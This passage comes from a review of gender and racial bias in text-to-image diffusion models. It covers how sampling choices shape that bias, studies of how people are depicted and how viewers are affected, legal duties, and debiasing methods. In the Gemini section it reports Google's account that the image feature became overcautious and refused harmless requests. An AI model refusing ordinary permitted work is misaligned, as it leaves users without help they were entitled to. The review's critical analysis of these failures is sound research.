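For a given prompt and a deterministic sampler, some random starting noise produces an image of a woman and the rest produces a man. The model and its settings determine the proportion of each. Stronger guidance, for example, can produce a man from the same noise that produced a woman under weaker guidance.

López Olmos and colleagues shifted SDXL's starting noise so that generation began more often from points that lead to images of women. The shift did not change what the model had learned about doctors.

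Guidance may concentrate the results for a prompt around the picture that the guided sampler makes when every number in the starting noise is zero. Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, derived this effect exactly for a simplified model in which the pictures for a prompt form several clusters and the pictures without a prompt form one broad cloud. In that model, guidance also exaggerates the features that distinguish each cluster.

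The theory puts an upper limit on the concentration, and the researchers found a limited version of it in large image models. They didn't study gender. But if the zero-noise picture of an engineer shows a man, this pull could favour men for a reason that the kelp grader calculation leaves out. One way to test that would be to generate one zero-noise picture per job and compare the gender it shows with how the gender split changes as guidance rises.

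### Measuring what the diffusion stage adds

Guidance, step count and starting noise affect the whole denoising process. In *Generated Bias*, Mandal, Leavy and Little (2024) tried to measure how much bias this process adds to the text encoder's bias. They generated 20 pictures for each of 28 prompts with DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion 2. Ten prompts named jobs, and the others described sports, objects and activities.

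They used CLIP to score how much closer each subject was to men than to women. The text score, TT, compares words with words, and the picture score, II, compares pictures with pictures. Two mixed scores, M₁ and M₂, compare pictures with words. Their two measures are

diffusion bias = | |II| − |TT| |

bias amplification = |(M₁ + M₂) / (2 · TT)|

For Stable Diffusion 2, nurses had a diffusion bias of 0.06 and an amplification of 7.04, while engineers had 0.01 and 1.71. In both models, diffusion bias averaged 0.05 across all subjects associated with women and 0.01 across those associated with men. Mandal and colleagues conclude that the diffusion process contributes to gender bias, especially for subjects associated with women.

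The formulas make that conclusion hard to accept as it stands. If the text leans male by 0.08 and the pictures by only 0.02, the diffusion bias is 0.06, even though the pictures are less skewed than the text. If the text leans male by 0.05 and the pictures lean female by 0.05, the diffusion bias is 0, even though the direction has reversed. The amplification measure divides by the text score, so it becomes very large when the text is nearly neutral, which could explain the value of 26 for gymnasts.

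The summary also wrongly gives a mean amplification of 3.15 for Stable Diffusion's male-associated subjects, when the highest value in that group is 2.87. The mean of the listed values is about 1.7, which makes the contrast with female-associated subjects larger than reported. The study is a reasonable first attempt at separating the stages, but it used only 20 pictures per subject and measured them only with CLIP, so it does not give a reliable estimate of how much the denoiser adds.

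### When the prompt names the gender

If a user asks for a female firefighter and gets one, there is no gender skew to count, but the picture may still show her differently from a male firefighter. *Stable Diffusion Exposed*, an early test of this, used the same starting noise for the neutral, feminine and masculine versions of each prompt, so any differences between the pictures came from the changed word.

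*Stable Diffusion Exposed* tested three versions of Stable Diffusion on prompts from four collections of image captions and on 811 sentences about people at work. An object detector then listed what was in each picture. Objects named in the prompt mostly appeared about equally often with feminine and masculine prompts, but objects the prompt left out did not. The study scored each object from 0 (it appears only with feminine prompts) to 1 (only with masculine ones). With captions from one collection, the scores for Stable Diffusion 2.0 were 0.22 for salad, 0.31 for child and 0.91 for baseball team.

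The objects in the neutral pictures were also more like those in the masculine pictures than those in the feminine ones. This held for all three versions and all five sets of prompts, though the differences were small. For the sentences about work, the similarity in Stable Diffusion 2.0 was 0.376 with the masculine pictures and 0.362 with the feminine ones. The detector missed many objects that people could see, so these scores are better for comparing prompts than for estimating how often an object appears.

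### Men working and women posing

Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Strike a POSE*, looked for differences in posture, gaze and activity as well as objects. They call such a difference "depiction bias" when the prompt specifies the gender. Their prompts asked for "a realistic photograph of" a man or a woman working in one of 20 jobs, from electrician (2.9% women in the US) to hairdresser (92.1%). They tested Stable Diffusion 2.0, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, FLUX.1-dev and PixArt-Σ, another transformer model.

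Each pair of pictures used the same starting noise. The method, called POSE, then worked as follows:

1. A vision-language model described each person's activity, gaze, expression, body, framing, clothing, grooming and objects, with instructions never to mention gender.
2. The researchers grouped similar phrases into between 533 and 599 visual concepts per generator, such as "looking at camera", before comparing the men with the women.
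3. The vision-language model answered yes or no for every concept in every picture.
4. The researchers subtracted the men's results from the women's.

The analysis leaves out hair length, facial hair and cosmetics, because those may simply show that the model followed the request. It sorts the remaining concepts into structure (activity, gaze, posture, framing and objects) and presentation (expression, clothing and jewellery).

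In images from all four generators, women were less often working or looking down at the task than men, and more often idle or posing. Men more often held the tools of the job, such as a firefighter's hose, a janitor's mop or a judge's gavel. They also wore watches and glasses more often, although nothing in the prompt called for them. Women looked younger than men in 79 of the 80 combinations of job and generator, by an average of 1.8 to 9.1 years depending on the generator.

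These are differences in averages, and some are modest. Women in Stable Diffusion 3.5 pictures were 6 percentage points less likely than men to be performing a task when Gemini 3.5 Flash, the main model used for descriptions, described the pictures, and 19 points less likely when Claude Sonnet 5.5 did. Every main gap had the same direction in both models' descriptions, but the size evidently depends on which model describes the pictures. No human annotators checked the pictures.

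Chakraborty and colleagues also generated men and women without naming a job, which lets them split each gap:

gap in a job = gap without a job + role-specific gap

Bare shoulders, for example, were about 60 points more common in plain portraits of women than in those of men, but the difference vanished when the people wore work clothes. The role-specific part of the gap is therefore about −60 points, which cancels the general part. By contrast, gender gaps in activity and head position were absent from plain portraits and appeared once the prompt named a job.

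The researchers conclude that the job causes the gap in posture. For activity, the comparison partly guarantees this result, because nobody in a plain portrait is doing a task. Comparing women and men who are reading or gardening would better test whether the gap depends on paid work or appears with any activity. The result for head position is more informative, since people in a portrait can look down.

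The overall gap in structure did vary with the job, and tended to be larger in jobs with fewer women. The rank correlations ranged from −0.40 to −0.64 across the four generators, and one was not statistically significant. The general pattern was similar across generators, but the jobs with the largest gaps differed much more.

In FLUX, raising the guidance strength from 2.5 to 5 increased the structural gap from 0.41 to 0.60 standard deviations. Increasing guidance can therefore strengthen a stereotype about how women look at work, even when the prompt fixes how many women appear.

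### Early steps fix the layout

Chakraborty and colleagues decoded the unfinished pictures at each step to find out when the difference in layout between the man's picture and the woman's forms. In Stable Diffusion 2.0, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX, the difference reached 80% of its final size after 11 or 12% of the steps. In PixArt-Σ, this took about 25% of the steps.

The researchers then prompted for one gender in the early steps and switched to the other for the rest. In FLUX, they switched after 6 of 28 steps. The final picture kept 81% of the first gender's layout, and only 50% of the pictures showed the second gender. That share was 71% in Stable Diffusion 2.0, 81% in Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 100% in PixArt-Σ, so gender forms later in PixArt-Σ.

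The FLUX result is consistent with the steering experiments by Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön, in which generated people matched their assigned gender less often when steering began later. Both suggest that within roughly the first quarter of FLUX's steps, gender becomes hard but not impossible to change.

The proposed correction, Early Attribute Marginalization, uses this timing. For the first K steps, the sampler averages the predictions for both genders:

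prediction = ½ · n̂("man working as…") + ½ · n̂("woman working as…")

After that, it follows only the user's prompt. In the idealised account, averaging the predictions favours layouts in proportion to √(p_man · p_woman), where p_man and p_woman are a layout's probabilities for each gender. A layout with probabilities of 0.40 for men and 0.10 for women gets a weight of 0.20, while one with 0.25 for both gets 0.25. Averaging therefore favours layouts that men and women have in common.

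The table gives results on 1,000 new pairs per generator. The structural gap is measured in standard deviations, and a gap of 0 means the model shows men and women alike on average.

| Generator | Structural gap, unmodified | Structural gap, corrected | Reduction | Role-specific gaps left | Pictures with the requested gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 0.42 | 0.03 | 93% | 38% | 95.2% |
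| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 0.61 | 0.02 | 97% | 28% | 99.9% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.56 | 0.12 | 79% | 42% | 98.6% |
| PixArt-Σ | 0.83 | 0.14 | 83% | 40% | 100.0% |

The reduction of 79 to 97% comes from a score in which opposite gaps can cancel, as when a correction leaves women 10 points less likely to hold a tool but makes them 10 points more likely to look at their work. The column of role-specific gaps adds up the sizes of the gaps regardless of direction, and by that measure the method removes 58 to 72%. Some of what remains is random variation, which cannot cancel out when only sizes are added.

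Fair Diffusion shows why the second measure matters. Chakraborty and colleagues used it to steer each gender away from its stereotype. In Stable Diffusion 2.0, it reduced the structural gap to 0.02, but the role-specific gaps grew to 129% of their original size because the method reversed some of them. In one pair of janitors, the woman now mopped while the man stood by.

Averaging the predictions works better than averaging the text embeddings of the two prompts. In FLUX, both methods removed about the same amount of the structural gap, but pictures made with averaged embeddings showed the requested gender only 84% of the time. The correction needs no training and takes about 1.2 times as much computation as ordinary sampling.

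The method narrows gaps much less in features that form late. The gap in presentation fell by only 13 to 28% and the age gap by 29 to 40%, while women wore jewellery slightly more often. Part of the improvement in structure came from showing men at work less often, by 2 to 6 percentage points. The method also changed perceived skin tone in about half of the pairs, which could be a serious side effect for someone who has already balanced a set of pictures by race.

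Before any correction, these sets contained almost exactly as many women as men in every job, because the prompts specified this. An audit that only counts people would find them balanced, with an FD close to 0, even though they showed men working more often and women posing more often. Methods such as FairFlow, which steer each picture towards a chosen gender in the early steps, could also introduce that gender's usual layout. FairFlow's test prompts were for "a photo of a face", so its scores don't measure whether the women it added were doing the job.

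## Effects on viewers and the legal duties of deployers

People who see skewed pictures could come to believe that very few engineers are women, or become less likely to pick a woman for an engineering job. In short online experiments, such pictures changed people's estimates and quick judgements more reliably than they changed underlying attitudes.

### Guesses about who does a job

*AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki, 2024) reports four preregistered survey experiments in the US, two of them about jobs. In the gender experiment, people looked at six AI-generated faces of accountants, mathematicians or tailors, then estimated what percentage of Americans in that job are men. Some saw six men made with SDXL. Others saw three men and three women, made with a version of SDXL that the researchers had fine-tuned to balance gender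 and race. The race experiment used chefs, dietitians and journalists, and compared six white faces with one face from each of six racial groups. The researchers told some participants that AI had made the pictures and others that an artist had. For each question, another 135 people answered without seeing any pictures.

People who saw the balanced set gave lower estimates of the share of men than people who saw no pictures, and those who saw six men gave higher ones. The mixed-race set lowered estimates of the share of white people, but the all-white set had no significant effect. Labelling the pictures as AI-generated made no significant difference. The text reports which differences were significant but not their sizes. The researchers planned for samples of 135 to detect an effect of half a standard deviation, so the null results don't rule out smaller effects.

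Six men in a row is a realistic result for some of these jobs. Based on the researchers' count of 10,000 SDXL pictures per job, it would happen about 56% of the time for accountants and 97% of the time for tailors. Six white chefs in a row would happen only about 5% of the time.

The race experiment also drew participants' attention to what it was testing by asking them to record the perceived race of each face just before they gave their estimate. A lower estimate is not always more accurate. If men hold 70% of kelp-grading jobs, a balanced set of pictures could move someone's estimate from a correct 70% to an incorrect 60%.

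*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) measured choices instead of estimates. Participants saw photographs of six people at a time, a man and a woman from each of three racial groups (white, Asian and Black), and picked the person most likely to be a financial manager. After 100 choices, they viewed Stable Diffusion's pictures of financial managers, three at a time for 1.5 seconds, and then made 100 more choices. White men made up 85% of the generated pictures.

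The share of choices that went to white men rose from 32.4% to 38.2%. More than half of that increase came from Asian women, whose share fell from 20.2% to 17.1%. In a control group that saw abstract fractals, the share for white men fell from 28.4% to 27.3%. The two groups' changes differed by 0.46 standard deviations. Because the experiment had only 100 participants in total, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 13 percentage points. A follow-up experiment replicated the effect, but the researchers did not test how long it lasts. Participants also knew that the pictures showed financial managers, so some may simply have repeated the pattern they had just seen.

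### Automatic associations

Someone's estimate can change without their attitude changing. *Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans’ Implicit Bias* (Sim, Brigham and colleagues, 2025) tested attitudes with an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people sort words. A positive score means that someone sorts faster when "he" and "genius" share a key than when "she" and "genius" do, which indicates an association between men and brilliance.

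The three studies had 1,881 US participants, who believed they were evaluating a new image generator. They chose prompts from a list that included 12 jobs, six stereotypically male and six stereotypically female, and saw four pictures for each. The researchers controlled how many of the four showed women. The session took about 15 minutes. The table gives the average association scores, where 0 means no association.

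| Pictures shown for each job | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (association test only) | – | 0.18 | – |
| None (pictures of neutral objects instead) | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Four of the stereotypical gender | 0.18 | – | – |
| Three of the stereotypical gender, one random | 0.15 | – | – |
| Two women and two men | 0.22 | – | 0.17 |
| Four of the opposite gender | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

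Stereotypical pictures did not strengthen the association. The result for four stereotypical pictures makes a rise of more than about 0.16 standard deviations unlikely. Sim and colleagues suggest that a brief exposure may not be enough to strengthen a stereotype people already hold.

Sim and colleagues emphasise the effect of pictures that reverse the stereotype, but the evidence for it is weak. Compared with pictures of neutral objects, these pictures lowered the score by 0.29 standard deviations in Study 1 and by a non-significant 0.13 in Study 2. The reduction in Study 2 was significant only in comparison with people who had seen no pictures (0.21, p = 0.049). In Study 3 the score was slightly higher. A simple average of the three results is a reduction of about 0.11, and its 95% confidence interval just includes zero. They speculate that political news in early 2025 made participants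 less receptive in Study 3, but they did not test this.

None of the picture sets in Study 1 changed what people openly said about gender and brilliance. More frequent users of image generators expressed more sexist views, but this is only a correlation. The pictures they saw may have influenced them, or they may differ from less frequent users in other ways. Some participants took the association test again about ten weeks later, but Sim and colleagues report the results only in an appendix.

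### Evidence from image search

A longer experiment on gendered pictures used Google searches rather than generated images. In *Online images amplify gender bias*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) asked a nationally representative US sample to look up 22 jobs each. Of the 423 people who finished, some searched for pictures and some for written descriptions in the news, while a control group searched for unrelated things such as apples. After each search, they rated a job on a scale from −1 (female) to 1 (male) according to the gender they associated with it. The task took about 35 minutes.

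People who searched for pictures gave ratings that were, on average, 0.06 further from neutral than those of the text group or the control group. For "model", the average rating was −0.62 after picture searches and −0.32 after text searches. In an implicit association test linking men with science and women with the arts, the picture group scored 0.11 higher than the control group, but not significantly higher than the text group (a difference of 0.05, p = 0.09). Three days later, only the picture group still differed significantly from the control group.

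That is the best evidence here of an effect lasting beyond the session, though Guilbeault and colleagues call the implicit results "suggestive" because implicit scores were less stable across their studies than explicit ratings. Their experiment differs from Sim and colleagues' in its length, in the association it tested, and in using pictures that participants had found for themselves. Any of these differences could explain why only one of the experiments found stronger bias after gendered pictures.

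### From beliefs to decisions

There is less evidence about what people do after seeing skewed pictures. In *Stereotypes in Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content*, Gao, Xia and Zhong (2025) ran five preregistered experiments in which 2,994 US adults chose among AI-generated images. When more of the available images were stereotypical, people were more likely to choose one. Awareness of the stereotype led people to correct their choice only if they considered the stereotype harmful. A designer who picks one of four generated images of engineers can therefore pass on the generator's skew even if their beliefs stay the same.

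Sim and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Vlasceanu and Amodio in which people who had seen stereotypical image-search results favoured men more in hiring decisions than people who had seen less stereotypical ones. None of these experiments followed real recruiters, or teenagers choosing a career, after they had seen generated pictures. The experiments varied who appeared in the pictures, but did not test the effect of showing women posing while men worked. An employer could provide some of the missing evidence by randomly assigning balanced or default pictures to otherwise identical job advertisements and comparing who applies.

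### Duties on the developer

The duties that the EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) places on developers mostly concern documentation. The Act does not require generated pictures to include a set share of women or of any racial group. Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, an image generator normally counts as a general-purpose model if its training took more than 10²³ computing operations. Since August 2025, the developer of such a model has had to keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

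The documentation must describe how the developer selected the training data and, where applicable, its methods for detecting identifiable biases. This provision does not require the developer to remove any bias it finds. Regulators can request the documentation, but the developer need not publish it. Models under a free and open-source licence are exempt from this duty unless they pose systemic risk, so it may not cover some of the downloadable models that researchers audit most.

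The Act also requires providers of image generators to mark their output as artificial in a machine-readable way, and deployers to disclose deepfakes. It set August 2026 as the starting date for these duties, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed extra time for generators already on the market. The duties address deception. A visible label would probably not remove the effect of a skew, because AlDahoul and colleagues found no significant difference between pictures attributed to AI and pictures attributed to an artist.

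Companies that sell AI to the US federal government face a separate rule. Executive Order 14319, issued in July 2025, directs agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. In December 2025, the White House budget office issued guidance telling agencies to write these principles into their contracts. The order defines a language model by its ability to answer in natural language, so it more clearly covers a chatbot that also generates images than a stand-alone image generator. But the preamble cites as a problem a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures in images, apparently referring to the errors that led Google to pause Gemini's images of people.

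Under the neutrality principle, developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A hidden instruction that adds "female" to half of all prompts for engineers could breach a contract that includes this principle, while a diversity setting that users can see and control would be easier to defend. The order does not specify what an engineer should look like when the prompt doesn't mention gender. It also places no duty on a private company that uses a generator for its own advertising.

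### Duties that depend on the use

A picture of a male engineer can be lawful in a slide deck but cause legal problems in a recruitment campaign. In the US, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act bars employers and employment agencies from publishing job advertisements that indicate a preference based on race or sex, with a narrow exception for jobs where sex is a genuine requirement. The same rule applies to photographs and generated images.

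One picture of a man in a job advertisement would rarely indicate a preference for men, but a long series might. In *Ragin v. New York Times* (1991), a federal appeals court allowed a claim to proceed over housing advertisements whose models were almost all white. The case is only an analogy for job advertisements because it concerned the Fair Housing Act, but Title VII has a similar ban on advertisements that indicate a preference. The case suggests that an employer should review a whole campaign instead of approving pictures one at a time. Title VII also protects men and white applicants, so a campaign that deliberately showed only women could raise the same question.

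EU law also covers recruitment. In the *Feryn* case (2008), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an employer discriminated by publicly stating that it would not hire people of a certain ethnic origin, even though no applicant had complained. Pictures are much less explicit than such a statement, and it is unclear how far the ruling would extend to them. Outside employment, the EU's 2004 directive on equal treatment of men and women in goods and services expressly excludes the content of media and advertising.

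The AI Act's stricter rules for "high-risk" systems cover AI intended for recruitment, including systems that target job advertisements at particular people. The system that decides who sees an advertisement could therefore qualify as high-risk, but a generator that only illustrates it normally would not. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for recruitment systems. Companies that run such systems can find the applicable date in the Act's current consolidated text.

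British advertising rules come closest to regulating stereotypes directly. Since June 2019, the industry's code has banned gender stereotypes that are likely to cause harm or serious or widespread offence. That August, the Advertising Standards Authority ruled against a Volkswagen advertisement that showed men as astronauts and an athlete, and a woman sitting beside a pram. The ruling was based on what the men and women were doing, so a campaign with equal numbers of each could still break the rule. Chakraborty and colleagues found a milder form of this contrast in generated pictures, where men were more often at work and women more often idle or posing.

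All of these rules concern a particular advertisement, employer or purchase, but a generator's skew is spread over millions of pictures, most of them harmless individually. *Users prefer generative AI to reflect real over idealized gender proportions* (Richter, Krügel and Uhl, 2026) cites a legal analysis by Hacker and colleagues that describes how a system that mostly shows white men in important jobs may discriminate over time even if no single picture does.

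### Which people a generator should show

Since the law leaves the default mostly open, developers have to choose one. People who want stereotyped defaults corrected argue that a generator applies the same default to millions of users who never asked for it. A child who sees only male pilots picks up an idea of who can be a pilot, whatever caused the skew. Some would aim to show each group equally often. Friedrich and colleagues also discuss temporarily over-representing a group, for example in advertisements, to draw attention to discrimination.

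The experiments partly support this view, since balanced pictures change people's estimates, but they provide much less evidence of lasting harm. Equal shares are harder to define for race than for gender, because the target depends on how many groups the developer counts.

Others want the pictures to match reality, so that a generator does not misinform people about the world. This can mean that the generator should be truthful, with output that matches the facts, or honest, with output that matches what it learned from its data, a distinction cited by Richter and colleagues. For pictures of jobs, a truthful generator would match the workforce and an honest one would match its training set, and the two can differ widely.

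Users seem to prefer images that match reality. Richter and colleagues asked 719 Americans to estimate the share of men or women in six categories, including CEOs, firefighters and nurses. Each participant then saw 11 AI-generated pictures for one category, each showing ten people, with the number of women ranging from zero to ten, and chose the most appropriate. On average, people chose a share close to their own estimate. For CEOs, they estimated 80% men and preferred about 66%. In only 5% of responses did participants favour an even split over the imbalance they believed to be real, and in 12% they favoured a majority for the under-represented gender. In another 14%, they chose pictures showing only the dominant gender, though they believed the category included both.

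However, the answers depend on how the question is asked. When Sim and colleagues asked people to choose a general policy, 44% chose accurate gender shares, 32% chose equal ones, and 18% said it didn't matter. Only 4% wanted more women than men to reduce inequality, and 1% wanted exaggerated gaps. Most women who had seen only neutral objects preferred accurate shares, but women who had just seen balanced or counter-stereotypical pictures most often chose equal ones. Men's preferences did not shift with what they had seen.

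Using these preferences as a guide is also circular. Richter and colleagues' participants wanted pictures to match reality as they perceived it, and AlDahoul and colleagues showed that pictures can change that perception. A generator designed to match its users' beliefs could end up matching beliefs it had helped create. Richter and colleagues do not treat popularity as settling the ethical question either.

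A third group argues that developers should not adjust demographics unless the user asks. On this view, a hidden change to a prompt such as "engineer" takes a decision away from the user, who could have asked for a female engineer if they wanted one. Such changes can also produce errors when the prompt describes a historical scene.

No unadjusted default exists, because developers already affect the gender balance when they select training pictures, write captions, set the guidance strength or add a system prompt, even if they never think about gender. A model that nobody has deliberately adjusted for gender may draw only female nurses, which matches neither parity nor the American workforce. Supporters of leaving models unadjusted can fairly reply that an accidental side effect differs from a deliberate, concealed intervention. Their objection is strongest against concealment. Richter and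 colleagues reach a similar position, although they accept that designers may have good reasons to depart from what users expect. They ask designers to state openly which values they have built in.

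## Ways to correct the skew and how they fail

Once deployers have decided which people a generator should show, they can adjust its output by changing the prompt, the sampling procedure, the activations or a small share of the weights. Few can afford to retrain a model from scratch on rebalanced data.

| Correction | What it changes | Access needed | What it leaves unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt rewriting | The text the model receives | The prompt | The whole model |
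| Guidance toward an attribute | The noise prediction at each step | The sampling code | All weights |
| Label-free self-correction | A U-Net's bottleneck activations | The activations during generation | All weights |
| Fine-tuning toward a target | Some weights, often in the text encoder | The weights, a classifier and several GPUs | The training data |

Steering inside the denoiser, as in DiffLens or FairFlow, needs about the same access to the model as label-free self-correction, but someone has to specify the groups first.

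### Rewriting the prompt

Customers of a closed product can rewrite their own prompts, and vendors also rewrite prompts for them. In July 2022, OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* introduced a system-level correction for prompts that describe a person without giving a race or gender, such as "firefighter". Users became 12 times more likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds. That figure measures whether users noticed variety, not how closely each group's share matched a target.

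OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) explains how rewriting worked in the next version. ChatGPT received the user's request, checked whether it left the people unspecified, and wrote a longer prompt for the image model. In an early trial, the people in the pictures were mostly white, young and female, so OpenAI changed ChatGPT's hidden instructions to make it describe a wider range of people, which left the image model's default unchanged.

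OpenAI scored several set-ups on how well their rewritten prompts matched the behaviour it wanted. Changing the instructions raised the score from 60.8 to 64.0, and adding a second language model to revise the result raised it to 77.1. The company launched the version that scored 64.0, partly because the second model would have added a delay. Early versions rewrote too much, adding people to scenes that had none and giving human traits to non-human things.

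Skew remained in a later test. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) compares DALL·E 3 with GPT-4o's image generator on open prompts such as "a doctor" and "a happy person". A chat model called DALL·E 3 and presumably did some rewriting of the prompts, yet 86% of the people in its images were men and 90% were white. For GPT-4o, the figures were 79% and 67%. The 2023 trial probably found more women because its users chose their own subjects, though the hidden instructions may also have changed in between. *ChatGPT image bias* (Popular AI, 2026) describes an instruction to give different ancestries equal probability, which a researcher extracted from ChatGPT in December 2023 and which was gone a month later.

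GPT-4o's overall share of women is 21%, but the share varies sharply between prompts. OpenAI generated 20 pictures for each prompt and found both genders for only 46% of the single-person prompts. If every picture had a 21% chance of showing a woman, about 99% of prompts would have produced both. The model evidently still draws only, or almost only, one gender for many prompts.

Current documentation contains less about demographics. According to OpenAI's developer pages, the chat model that passes prompts to the image tool automatically revises each one "for improved performance" and returns the new text in a field called "revised_prompt", but the pages don't mention race or gender. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* gives test results for categories such as sexual content, hate and violence, but none for demographic representation, which the 2025 card did cover. By contrast, Microsoft's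 *Prompt transformation* listed more diverse images among the goals of rewriting prompts for DALL·E 3. Microsoft's customers could read the rewritten prompt but could not turn the feature off, and the company retired the model in March 2026. Customers can therefore see how one prompt was rewritten more easily than they can find out which demographic policy, if any, the rewriting follows.

### One diversity instruction in five models

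*Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (Raza, Powers and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an instruction in the prompt has the same effect across models and jobs. Five models were each given a plain prompt, such as "A CEO in an office", and a version that explicitly asked for diversity. Each model generated ten pictures per version for each of five jobs, and at least two annotators checked every picture. The table shows the percentage of women with each version of the prompt for four of the jobs.

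| Model | CEO | Nurse | Software engineer | Athlete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 70 → 100 | 30 → 29 | 60 → 100 | 90 → 71 |
| Imagen 4 | 50 → 90 | 100 → 40 | 0 → 90 | 40 → 100 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 56 → 33 | 100 → 100 | 0 → 43 | 40 → 22 |
| SDXL Turbo | 0 → 60 | 100 → 100 | 0 → 30 | 0 → 100 |
| Grok-2 | 0 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 0 → 100 | 0 → 10 |

The instruction changed Grok-2's CEOs from all men to all women but hardly affected its athletes. Only Imagen drew noticeably more male nurses. The instruction also overcorrected for race. Imagen's CEOs went from all white to 89% Asian and 11% Black, while SDXL Turbo drew every nurse and software engineer as Black. With ten pictures per cell, chance could explain FLUX's drop from 56% to 33% women among CEOs, but not Grok-2's change from no women to all women.

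One likely reason for the overshoot is that a model generates each picture independently. It can't alternate between men and women, so if the word "diverse" steers it away from the usual CEO, it may draw a woman every time. A program that adds "female" to a random half of the prompts would avoid this problem, although Raza and colleagues didn't test one.

DALL·E 3's starting figures are also unusual, with women as 70% of CEOs and only 30% of nurses. Automatic rewriting may already have added a diversity instruction to the neutral prompts, in which case the comparison is between prompts with one such instruction and prompts with two.

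### Why Google paused Gemini's images of people

Google's attempt to broaden the range of people in Gemini's pictures failed publicly within three weeks. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at the company, gave its account on 23 February 2024 in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024). Google had tuned the feature, which used the image model Imagen 2, to avoid violent or sexual images and depictions of real people. It also wanted open prompts, such as one for football players, to produce a range of people, because Gemini has users all over the world.

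Raghavan says that the tuning did not allow for prompts that "should clearly not show a range", and that over time the model became so cautious that it refused harmless requests. Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024) lists Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings among the results, along with an apparent refusal to draw white people. Raghavan denied that Google had intended Gemini to refuse images of any group.

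The historical errors show that a prompt can imply race without a race word. "A German soldier in 1943" names no race, but the date and the army largely determine it. A correction has to recognise that context, whether it acts on the prompt or on the weights, and Raghavan doesn't specify which Google had tuned.

Google stopped generating any images of people, as Morris (2024) reported on 22 February in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*. Raghavan promised significant improvements and extensive testing before the feature returned, but said he could not rule out further embarrassing results. Gemini has since resumed generating images of people, but almost all the people it generated in Balestri's 2026 audit were white. Any correction still in place was therefore far too weak to produce an even racial mix for prompts such as "a person".

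OpenAI's 2025 card includes a test for the same kind of error. It uses prompts such as "the founding fathers", where the expected group is clear, and measures how often the pictures match it. DALL·E 3 scored 92% and GPT-4o 97%. A developer could get a perfect score by never diversifying pictures, so the result means little without the figures for open prompts.

### Pushing the sampler toward a group

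Fair Diffusion leaves the user's prompt alone and changes the denoiser's predictions. Friedrich and colleagues built it in three steps:

1. A lookup table checks whether the prompt contains a job that needs correcting.
2. A random draw picks a gender, with a 50% chance of each.
3. During denoising, the sampler pushes the picture toward that gender and away from the other.

When the draw picks a woman, the prediction is, in simplified form,

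guided prediction = n̂(∅) + w · [n̂(job) − n̂(∅)] + s · [n̂("female person") − n̂("male person")]

The first two terms are ordinary classifier-free guidance, and s sets how strongly the last term pushes the image toward a woman. If ordinary guidance gives 0.40 for one number in the latent, the predictions for "female person" and "male person" are 0.13 and 0.11, and s = 5, the result is 0.40 + 5 × (0.13 − 0.11) = 0.50. Reversing the sign of the last term pushes the image toward a man instead.

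Friedrich and colleagues tested this on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 150 jobs, 64 of which leaned female and 86 male. The median share of women in each group moved to between 46% and 54%. Some jobs remained uneven, and a median near one half can hide large skews in individual jobs. "Dishwasher" was especially hard to correct because the word also means a machine. Instructions to depict non-binary people gave unstable results.

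*Fully Unsupervised Self-debiasing of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Korada, Lolla and Biswas, 2025) reports a less favourable result for Fair Diffusion. For pictures of faces, the method reduced the Fairness Discrepancy (FD) only from 0.317 to 0.227, or from about a 72/28 split to 66/34. The random draw splits the pushes toward "male" and "female" evenly, but the pictures can still be skewed. If the push toward "male" is too weak to change a picture of a nurse, the picture still shows a woman.

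He, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Debiasing Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, set the strength by trial and measurement instead. They generate 100 pictures, classify the people, and give each group a weight equal to its share of the pictures minus the share it would have if all groups were equally represented. Stable Diffusion drew 74% men for prompts about a "person", so men got a weight of 0.74 − 0.50 = 0.24 and women got −0.24. The sampler then steers away from groups with positive weights and toward those with negative ones. Men's share fell to 48% after one round and was 49% after the second. The weights depend on the measured pictures, so a new model or a very different prompt may need new weights.

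Both methods can aim for something other than parity. Friedrich and colleagues mention a 70/30 split, or one that follows a country's employment statistics. They also warn that a malicious user could reverse the guidance and strengthen a stereotype.

### Fine-tuning toward a target

Fine-tuning builds the correction into weights, so ordinary prompts and samplers can use it. The method in Shen, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*, repeats four steps:

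1. Generate a batch of pictures, 24 in the gender experiment, from one job prompt.
2. Use a classifier to estimate the gender of each face.
3. Assign each picture a target gender so that the batch matches the chosen distribution with as little change as possible.
4. Adjust the weights to bring the faces closer to their targets, with penalties for unrealistic faces and for changing the rest of the picture.

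If a batch shows 20 men and four women and the target is parity, step 3 selects about eight of the men to be changed to women. It tends to select those whose faces the classifier scores as least clearly male.

In step 4, an exact calculation traces the error back through about 20 denoising steps. Each step depends on the one before, so the corrections become huge and erratic. Shen and colleagues instead treat each step's input as fixed, which makes training stable enough to work. The gender experiment used 1,000 jobs for training and 50 others for testing, and took about 48 hours on eight A100 GPUs.

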